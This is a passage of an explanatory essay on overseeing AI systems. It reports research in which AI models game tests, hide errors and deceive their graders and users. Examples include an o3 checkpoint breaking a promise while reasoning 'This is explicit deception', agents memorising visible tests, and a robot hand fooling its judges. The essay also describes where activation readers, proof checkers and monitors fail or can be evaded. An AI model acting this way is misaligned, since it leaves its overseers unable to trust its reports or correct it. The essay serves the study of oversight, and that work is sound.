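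This is a large relative improvement, but the auditors still failed about six times in seven. The descriptions helped them explain the odd habits more than find new ones. Verbalisers mentioned reward models when they read a layer just before the middle of the network, but not when they read one two-thirds of the way through. When auditors could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included those about the invented paper, searching worked well and the descriptions added nothing. When they could search all the training data, they mostly looked at the later stages, and the descriptions raised their success rate.

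The descriptions also suggested that Claude often represented being in a test without saying so. Anthropic found signs of this in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. But on a test of whether Claude would use blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness than Claude openly expressed. The researchers had sampled 50 positions from replies thousands of tokens long, and even positions right next to where Claude explicitly stated its suspicion showed no sign of it.

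An overseer therefore has to know which positions to read, or read almost all of them. Reading every position in the 13-million-token run that Pilditch and colleagues summarised would produce about 6.5 billion tokens of text, at 500 tokens per description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit for a single transcript at around ten thousand tokens.

### Asking questions of activations

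An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question about them. The overseer of the Word agent might ask, "Is the page number centred?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about the other model's instructions, classify the text it was reading, and predict the words before or after a given position.

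Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models that others had trained to give hints about a secret word but never say it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. The researchers warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and will answer even when they have little information.

A question directs the oracle to what the overseer cares about, but the oracle can also build a plausible answer from the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about ten points. One oracle, given activations from a request about bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

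An overseer could cope with some wrong answers if the oracle's confidence showed which ones to doubt. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, using 20 secret words and 6,000 samples per method for each of four oracles. Asking the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle answered "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong.

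Giving the oracle a list of the 20 possible words, and measuring how probable it found each one, worked much better:

| Oracle | Correct when writing freely | Correct when scoring the 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Guessing at random from the list of 20 words would be right 5% of the time. With the list, at least 90% of the more confident half of each oracle's answers were right. Almost every wrong free-text answer named none of the 20 words, and was often something generic like "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the same oracle picked the right word when given the list, so its free-text answers were leaving out information it had.

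An overseer checking a footer can easily list the possible answers: centred, left, right or missing. An auditor looking for an unknown motive can't, and Torrielli and colleagues describe this as the hardest case and the most important one for auditing. They suggest asking the same question twenty times, treating the level of agreement as the confidence, and then checking the most confident answers by hand.

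### Blind spots in the reader

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles read a model worse after training on that model's activations. They trained versions of a small model to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on those versions' activations.

For models trained only to give hints about a hidden word, an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret, identified the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word.

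A simple classifier could still find the missing word in the oracle's internal states. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of oracle training from some of the middle layers, the word again became more probable as an answer. The oracle had apparently learned not to say it. Training may have taught it to ignore anything present in every example, because such information never helped distinguish one answer from another, but the experiments don't establish this.

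The study covers one small model and artificial secrets. If the effect generalizes, an oracle trained on the agent it oversees could be least able to report a motive the agent always has. An overseer could compare that oracle's answers with those of an oracle trained on an earlier version of the agent.

### Words the model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens is another way to read activations, and it doesn't need a trained translator. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how small changes to an activation affect what the model is likely to say, now or later in the text. They average these effects over a thousand passages to get one matrix *J* for each layer. For an activation *h*, the lens computes

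scores = W · norm(J h)

where norm is a rescaling step and *W* is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible next tokens. The highest scores give a list of words that the activation generally inclines the model to say. In a case much like the rigged calculator, the list included "hiding" before the tool had returned its wrong answer and "secret" immediately after.

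The words on these lists can correspond to causes of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of the blackmail test. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions in its activations that represented words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which its output called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

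The lens has large gaps. It covers only concepts that fit into a single token, its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and it misses content that the model isn't poised to put into words. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) describes an experiment that illustrates this last gap. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". Asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, Claude now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Some other part of its activations was evidently controlling the language it wrote in. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass the representations that the lens can read.

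Their results also show that variance can be a poor measure of importance. They divided the model's representations of various concepts into a part that the lens could read, which typically held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. When they swapped the readable part for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. A verbaliser that explained 80% of the variance could therefore omit everything that determines what the model is about to report.

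### A translator that has learned its job

Reading activations resembles sensory substitution because both turn a foreign signal into a code that people already know how to use. They differ mainly in who does the learning. The vOICe converts every image to sound by the same published rule, and its users practise for tens of hours to understand the sounds. People can read a verbaliser's output immediately because a model has done the learning, but nobody can state the rule the verbaliser follows, and its mistakes are as fluent as its correct descriptions. The Jacobian lens falls between the two, since it applies the same matrix to every activation in a layer and leaves people to interpret the resulting list of words.

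Bach-y-Rita's volunteers could touch the cup to check what they perceived. Researchers who read activations have no such check, so they often create one, such as a planted secret or a rigged tool. These tests can show that an activation reader works on the kinds of content people know how to plant. As with the reporter in the vault, a reader that succeeds when people know the answer may still fail when they don't.

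### Training against the readings

If a reading shows that a model means to mislead its grader, a developer may be tempted to penalise such readings in training. The penalty could make the model more honest, or it could change how the model represents its intention so that the verbaliser no longer mentions it. The readings would look equally clean in both cases, so the developer could not use them to tell whether the model still meant to mislead.

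Gurnee and colleagues show that the same training can change both what a model is ready to say and how it behaves. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted, and the model's behaviour improved. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so they helped produce it. But this training rewarded good reflections, and penalising bad lens readings would create a different incentive.

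The usual precaution is to keep the reader out of training and use it only for audits. This is easier at present because verbalisers take too much compute to run on every token of a large training run. But simpler readers need less compute, and Anthropic is trying to reduce how much its own readers need.

Audits can create a similar pressure if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes. Suppose an audit catches 90% of deceptive models, and every retraining attempt produces a deceptive model with an independent chance of escaping. The chance that at least one passes within 20 attempts is about 88%. It is safer to find the cause of a failed audit, as Anthropic did when it traced the Russian replies to faulty training data.

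## The case for checking results instead of following the work

Someone who couldn't find the factors of 8,633 can still confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Some software testers and mathematicians would oversee AI in the same way, by checking its results. If something trustworthy can test what an agent produced, the overseer doesn't need to watch the work, hear a description of it or read the agent's activations. For the Word footer, a short script could open the saved file and check that the footer has a page number in a centred paragraph, regardless of how the agent put it there or whether it reported "done".

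The value of this approach depends on how good the check is, and mathematicians have the best one.

### How a proof checker works

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the axioms and rules of logic. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could in theory check such a proof by hand, but they generally leave this to software because there are so many steps. Lean is the system mathematicians use most.

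Lean treats a statement as a type, a label for a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. If *p* is a proof of A and *f* is a proof that A implies B, then applying *f* to *p* gives a proof of B. The checker works out the type of each such combination and rejects it if *p* is a proof of something other than A. A long proof nests a vast number of these steps, and at the end the checker compares the type of the whole proof with the theorem.

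*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as a small trusted program that must check every proof. A sound kernel will reject a bad proof whatever its source, so the language model that wrote the proof and the software that expands short commands into full steps can both be unreliable. The overseer has to trust the kernel and the axioms, and understand the theorem, but can ignore the proof.

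### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no comments (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct.

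What people had to read was a definition that was already in Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

They also had to be sure that Mathlib defines ζ and the other terms correctly. Experts in Lean and number theory have vetted the statement. Nobody had to read the 175,187 files, or the unpublished prose version, which Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts at 60,000 pages. Computers did the remaining checks, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes:

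1. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof.
2. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in it was exactly Mathlib's statement, which ruled out a quietly redefined ζ.
3. Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the export.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without this step, a proof could pass by adding its conclusion as a new axiom. On powerful computers, one independent checker checked the full proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes.

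The checks established that the hypothesis is true, but not why. Maier points out that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses without fully proving any of them. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed all six checkers that Rubinstein ran on it. Mathematicians need an explanation if they want to use the proof's ideas elsewhere, though not if they only need to know whether the hypothesis is true.

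### Proving the wrong statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and every *n* of at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement true but too weak would be more dangerous, because the statement could still have a valid proof.

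The formal statement may also leave out the main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with checked code might assume the check covered the main result.

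Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI translating a prose proof into Lean may change the proof's meaning to get it to compile. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Such a Lean proof can still be valid, but it doesn't show that the prose proof is valid, and the prose is the version most people would read.

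### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel skipped a check on part of certain definitions, which allowed anyone to prove a falsehood. An outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the same file because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its author had ported that part of the code from the kernel. An OpenAI researcher then used an AI to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all the ones the AI found. Extra checkers therefore help only if they fail for different reasons.

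The software around the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) used a bug in how Lean splits text strings to make a nonsensical proof appear with ticks beside it. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. But the case for that proof did not depend on what Lean displayed, because independent checkers had examined an inert export of it.

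Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, concedes that bugs could remain in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche into another programming language with a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same bugs.

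Breitner has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Agents have exploited ordinary software tests much more often.

### Passing tests without doing the task

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing shows only that the program handles that input. If the tests are a random sample of real use and the agent has never seen them, passing them is also evidence about how the program handles other inputs. For example, a program that fails on 1% of inputs has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 such tests. But if the agent can see the tests, it can write a program that looks up the 300 expected answers in a table. That program will pass every test and may fail on all other inputs.

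Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing visible tests can mislead. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from writing a parser for a data format to building the core of an operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which covered each feature separately. A hidden set combined the features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. The written specification already required the combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets. The measure was

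gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The agent Claude Code had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for a solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

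Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", though some of it presumably comes from programs that were written honestly but whose parts don't work together. That may be why weaker models had larger gaps in their study. By contrast, stronger models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where an agent can pass only by cheating. Newer models still look for shortcuts. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tried to find the answers to hard coding tasks instead of working them out.

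Passing a test is less reliable evidence that an agent solved the task properly when the task is harder. Suppose an agent solves a task properly 80% of the time and, when it can't, finds another way to pass half the time. Then one in nine of its passes is false. If it can solve the task only 10% of the time, about four in five are false. Hidden tests would catch many of these false passes, but the overseer has to keep the tests hidden and replace them once the agent has been trained on them.

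### Instruments and delayed outcomes

When an agent acts on the physical world, the overseer can measure the result. Suppose an agent runs a building's heating and reports that every room is at 20 degrees. The overseer can check this at one spot with a thermometer that the agent can't influence, but that thermometer doesn't measure the temperature in other rooms, the air quality or the fuel bill. The instrument also has to measure the result itself. The lamp at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

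As with proof checkers, a second instrument helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. If two sensors each miss 5% of faults independently, both will miss only 0.25% of them. But if 2% of faults make both sensors fail, perhaps by cutting a shared power supply, the pair misses about 2.1%, even though each sensor alone still misses 5%.

An overseer can also wait for the outcomes. Outcomes reflect causes that nobody thought to test for or measure, but they may arrive too late, and chance may obscure them. Suppose a bank's agent approves 50 loans a day and raises the default rate from its usual 2% to 3%. If the bank accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs the outcomes of about 1,400 loans to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The agent approves that many in four weeks. But if it takes a year to learn whether a loan has gone bad, the agent will have approved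 nearly 20,000 by the time the bank has those outcomes. The bank also won't know whether the agent or the economy caused the extra defaults, and it will never learn whether the applicants the agent rejected would have repaid their loans.

### What nobody wrote down

Tests and instruments cover only what somebody wrote down or chose to measure. This is known as the specification problem. The footer script would pass a white page number on a white page, and the overseer would have to add a new rule after each fault like this. The harder an agent searches for an easy way to pass, the more likely it is to find a fault that no rule covers.

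Side effects are especially easy to miss. A script that reads a document's footer won't reveal that the agent also deleted an appendix or emailed the file to a stranger. Comparing the document before and after the agent's work would reveal the missing appendix, but not the email.

Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a theorem doesn't act on anything. Even so, Xena's author tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

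Checking results works best in mathematics and in computations that other people can repeat. It works badly when the result takes years to appear, when a failed check comes too late to undo the harm, or when people disagree about what a good result is. A program can confirm that a eulogy is under five minutes long and spells everyone's name correctly, but it can't confirm that the eulogy will comfort the family.

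### Making more work checkable

Defenders reply that people can recast much more work in a checkable form now that AI has made this much easier. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) and Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, discuss extending the method to AI-written software with precise specifications and machine-checked proofs. An early example is con-leche, a proof checker that Claude wrote, along with the proof that it is sound, under Breitner's close supervision. It needs about 30% fewer instructions than the official Lean kernel to check Mathlib.

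Even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to get the specification right. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour formalizing mathematics on a large scale, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The Riemann hypothesis was easy to specify because its statement is short and was already in Mathlib. To understand what a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups establishes, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the AI had managed to prove it.

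## What happens when the AI can shape what the overseer sees

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used an early form of RLHF to teach simulated robots by having people choose between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball, and people rated this highly.

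The hand made many movements, people preferred the ones that looked like grasping, and training made those more frequent. This didn't require the hand to have any notion that people were watching.

Researchers in sensory substitution and designers of nonvisual interfaces rarely face this problem. The cup in front of Bach-y-Rita's camera stayed the same whatever the volunteer thought of it, and a patient's oxygen level doesn't depend on which tone the anaesthetist prefers. But an AI system that learns from its overseer's approval changes in whatever way earns more approval. The people judging the hand were fooled even though they had raw video. Moving the camera would have helped, because the gap between hand and ball is obvious from the side. OpenAI instead drew thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge, which worked against this particular trick, but only after somebody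 had noticed it.

### What approval rewards

Lang and colleagues work out when training on partial views will go wrong. Let *s* now stand for a complete record of what happened, and *G*(*s*) for its true value to the overseer. The overseer sees only *O*(*s*) and has to guess what lies behind it. This guess is a belief *B*, which gives a probability to each record that might have produced the observation. The value that the record appears to have is

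G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

The overseer values *s* by averaging the true values of the records that the overseer thinks could explain the observation *s* produces, weighted by how likely the overseer thinks each record is. An overseer who is certain that the hand is holding the ball gives the clip the full value of a grasp.

The overseer can err in either direction:

overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

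underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Averaged over everything an agent does, this gives

average G_obs = average G + average E⁺ − average E⁻

The overseer wants a high average *G*, but RLHF maximises the average G_obs. If training produces an agent that looks better than the best possible agent but is actually worse, its E⁺ must be higher than the best agent's, or its E⁻ must be lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call behaviour that raises E⁺ and looks better as a result *deceptive inflation*. They call behaviour that lowers E⁻ but also reduces true value *overjustification*. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser proving how much work they did, when spending fifteen minutes on this would have left time to plan the next steps.

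They prove that an agent that is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these behaviours, compared with a truly optimal agent that RLHF would not have chosen. The proof assumes that each record always produces the same observation, that the overseer makes unlimited comparisons, and that the overseer's choices follow the S-shaped formula given earlier, with G_obs in place of *G*. Real people are less consistent, which Lang and colleagues expect to make matters worse, if anything.

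For the agent to gain by looking good, the overseer's belief about how it behaves also has to stay fixed while the agent changes. If overseers knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, their errors would cancel out on average and the agent would gain nothing by looking good. They could even rate it correctly without observing anything. In practice, people learn how an agent behaves mostly through the channel that it is learning to exploit.

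### Reading an empty log

A made-up case shows how both behaviours arise. An agent tries to install a program and then decides what to write in the log. A working installation is worth 1, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with the error hidden −2, because the user will waste time on it later. A successful installation leaves the log empty unless the agent adds a verbose record, which costs 0.4 because the user has to wade through it. The user believes that an empty log means success with probability *p* and a hidden failure otherwise, so an empty log looks worth

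p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

If *p* is 0.5, the four possible outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | True value | What the user sees | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, quiet | 1 | Empty log | −0.5 |
| Success, verbose | 0.6 | Full record | 0.6 |
| Failure, error shown | −1 | Error message | −1 |
| Failure, error hidden | −2 | Empty log | −0.5 |

After a failure, the agent would hide the error (deceptive inflation) whenever *p* exceeds 1/3, because hiding it earns a better rating. After a success, the agent earns a better rating by writing the verbose record (overjustification) whenever *p* is below about 0.87, although the user would be better off without that record.

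No value of *p* prevents both. Suppose the installation works 80% of the time. An agent that showed its errors and kept quiet about its successes would be worth 0.6 on average. Training on the user's ratings produces less:

| The user's belief | After a failure | After a success | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious: p below 1/3 | Shows the error | Writes a verbose log | 0.28 |
| Undecided: p from 1/3 to 0.87 | Hides the error | Writes a verbose log | 0.08 |
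| Trusting: p above 0.87 | Hides the error | Stays quiet | 0.40 |

The undecided user does worst because both distortions harm them. The trusting user does best on these numbers, but only because failures are rare and hiding one adds a loss of only 1. Their belief is unstable. All their logs are empty and a fifth of the installations have failed, so *p* drops to 0.8 once they discover this. The next round of training makes the agent document its successes, after which an empty log always means failure. When the user learns that too, the agent does best by showing its errors. The user ends up suspicious and well informed, and loses 0.4 on every success.

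Lang and colleagues' own example, an assistant that can hide error messages, works similarly. The assistant installs a graphics driver and then a second package. A failed second installation reduces the reward by 5, and hiding the failure reduces it by a further *r*. The user's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver. If the installation is worth attempting, RLHF trains the agent to hide failures whenever this suspicion is below 5/(5 + *r*). When *r* is 5, the agent learns to hide failures even if the user's suspicion is 49%. Simulated agents switched behaviour exactly where the formula predicted.

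A user's suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. If the second installation is likely to fail, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But stopping leaves the same log as attempting the second installation and hiding its failure, so a very suspicious user's ratings push the agent to attempt it anyway and leave the errors visible.

Hiding the error is an example of observation interference. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an action as interfering if another available action would have given the person a more informative signal about the state.

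### People judging trained models

In the best-known experiment with human judges, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 student programmers then judged the results. They had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more when they were right.

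RLHF made people approve the models' work more often but barely made it more correct. The share of incorrect programs that judges approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The share of incorrect answers they approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general reward model and from 41.0% to 65.1% with a task-specific one. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

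The trained models invented statistics and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on running tests, which faulty programs often passed. Training rewarded a program for passing its two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple ones. On one problem, a trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

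*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the original paper's code. For question answering, the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. It also left the passage out of the reward model's input. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not test human judges. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

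Given this criticism, the experiment is evidence about an overseer that cannot perceive the domain, because the reward model scored arguments about a passage it couldn't read. The model it trained became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The re-run suggests that accuracy improves when both models can read the passage. These results fit Lang and colleagues' theory, but they are not good evidence that RLHF misleads people when the reward model has the information it needs.

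Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's activations. Their method had found deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these programs. The model may have had no internal representation that its programs were wrong.

### Siding with the grader

The robot hand could exploit its judges without having an internal model of them. Current models know a great deal about how developers train and test them, so they can work out what is rewarded by the grader, the often automatic process that scores their outputs, and aim for that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims for a high score behaves identically to one that aims to do what the developers intend.

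Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about the grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proceed as follows:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership wants the opposite.
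2. They train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. They train another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how much their behaviour differs.

If the copies follow the grader's preference each time, the grader's wishes drive the model's behaviour. The documents need to describe both parties, because when they described only one, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt wouldn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

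They applied this to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
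| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing. In one transcript the researchers picked as a striking example, its reasoning included the words "This is explicit deception" before it used the tool. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

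The pattern also appeared in tasks that didn't involve honesty. The researchers varied who preferred which coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. The grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, leadership or the law, while the balance among the other three changed little.

To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party, and the method mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tried the method on models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one of these models, the grader's average advantage on one style choice was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model. In another, it was 15,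 up from 2.

These results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model receives. Højmark and colleagues warn that training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways, though this would not easily explain why the grader's influence grew between checkpoints.

The 9% is the worrying number for an overseer, because developers who tested the late checkpoint while it believed honesty was being graded would have seen a model that almost always kept its word. A safety test is also a channel, and its results can depend on what the model believes the test rewards.

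### Modelling the overseer's blind spots

One remedy is to correct for the overseer's mistakes without changing what the overseer sees. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this to the robot hand. If developers know that the person believed the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the person's approval as approval of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

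In four simulated cases like the installation examples, Lang and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF never learned the best behaviour. A version given the user's beliefs learned it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

The method can fail even when the developers know *B* exactly, because ratings may not contain enough information. Suppose the user with *p* = 0.5 rates an empty log at −0.5. If *a* is the value of a quiet success and *h* the value of a hidden failure, the rating reveals only that

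0.5a + 0.5h = −0.5

The true values, *a* = 1 and *h* = −2, satisfy this equation, but so do *a* = −2 and *h* = 1, which would make a hidden failure the best possible outcome. More ratings of empty logs cannot show which values are correct, because they all give the same equation. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for what the ratings leave undetermined, and show that some of the values that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

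Additional knowledge can remove the ambiguity. If the developers know that a quiet success is worth 0.4 more than a verbose one, the ratings of verbose logs give *a* = 1, and the equation then gives *h* = −2. Ratings from a second user with the same values but a different, known *p* would also remove the ambiguity, because they would provide a second equation. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

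Finding out what people believe is harder. People don't assign a probability to every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré assume that they think in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand", and judge how strongly each is present. They show that developers don't need to know a person's exact features if they have a model that can represent them. They suggest building this model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested this. Developers would then have to rely on their interpretation of one AI's activations to correct the training of another.

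### Letting a monitor see more than the overseer

Developers can also change what the evaluating side observes. A person may have time only for an agent's final answer, but another model can read the whole record of how the agent reached it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train such a monitor together with the agent:

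1. The agent does a task and earns a reward based on its final result.
2. The monitor reads the full record and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none.
3. A fixed verifier checks the accusation against the record.
4. If the accusation holds up, the monitor gains and the agent loses reward. If it doesn't, the monitor loses.

The monitor can therefore adapt as the agent finds new ways to deceive. In one test, agents answered questions with a search tool but also had access to a forbidden source that contained the answers. In another, they played professionals with a hidden motive or mistake, whom a user then questioned. The results for one agent, Qwen3-8B, were:

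| Training | Used the forbidden source | Answered correctly without it | Deceived the user in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for results only | 100% | 0% | 31% |
| With a fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 37% | 35% | 80% |
| With a fixed monitor that writes critiques | 25% | 38% | 97% |
| With a monitor that learns | 0% | 47% | 7% |
| With a smaller monitor that learns | 0% | 48% | 6% |

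The fixed monitors also failed in the role-play setting, though the figures there are imprecise. With the fixed monitor that gave a verdict, deception first declined and then rose sharply, because the agent had found lies that the monitor accepted and training reinforced them. For example, the agent would admit a mistake but present its malicious motive as an oversight.

Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is perfect and the penalty exceeds whatever the agent can gain by deceiving, every stable outcome of this game has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier, as long as its score is off by less than half the reward for a correct accusation on average and the penalty still exceeds the gain.

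That condition is hard to meet because the monitor has an incentive to mislead the verifier, which is itself an overseer. Li and colleagues require the monitor to quote its evidence, and a simple program checks that the quotation appears in the record. Without this check, the verifier accepted about half of the claims it should have rejected, and the agent used the forbidden source almost every time.

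The method works best for deception that leaves clear evidence in the record, such as the use of a forbidden tool. Training can still reward kinds of deception that neither the monitor nor the verifier recognises. The experiments used small models, and the monitor received a complete record that the agent could not alter.

### Sensors the agent cannot touch

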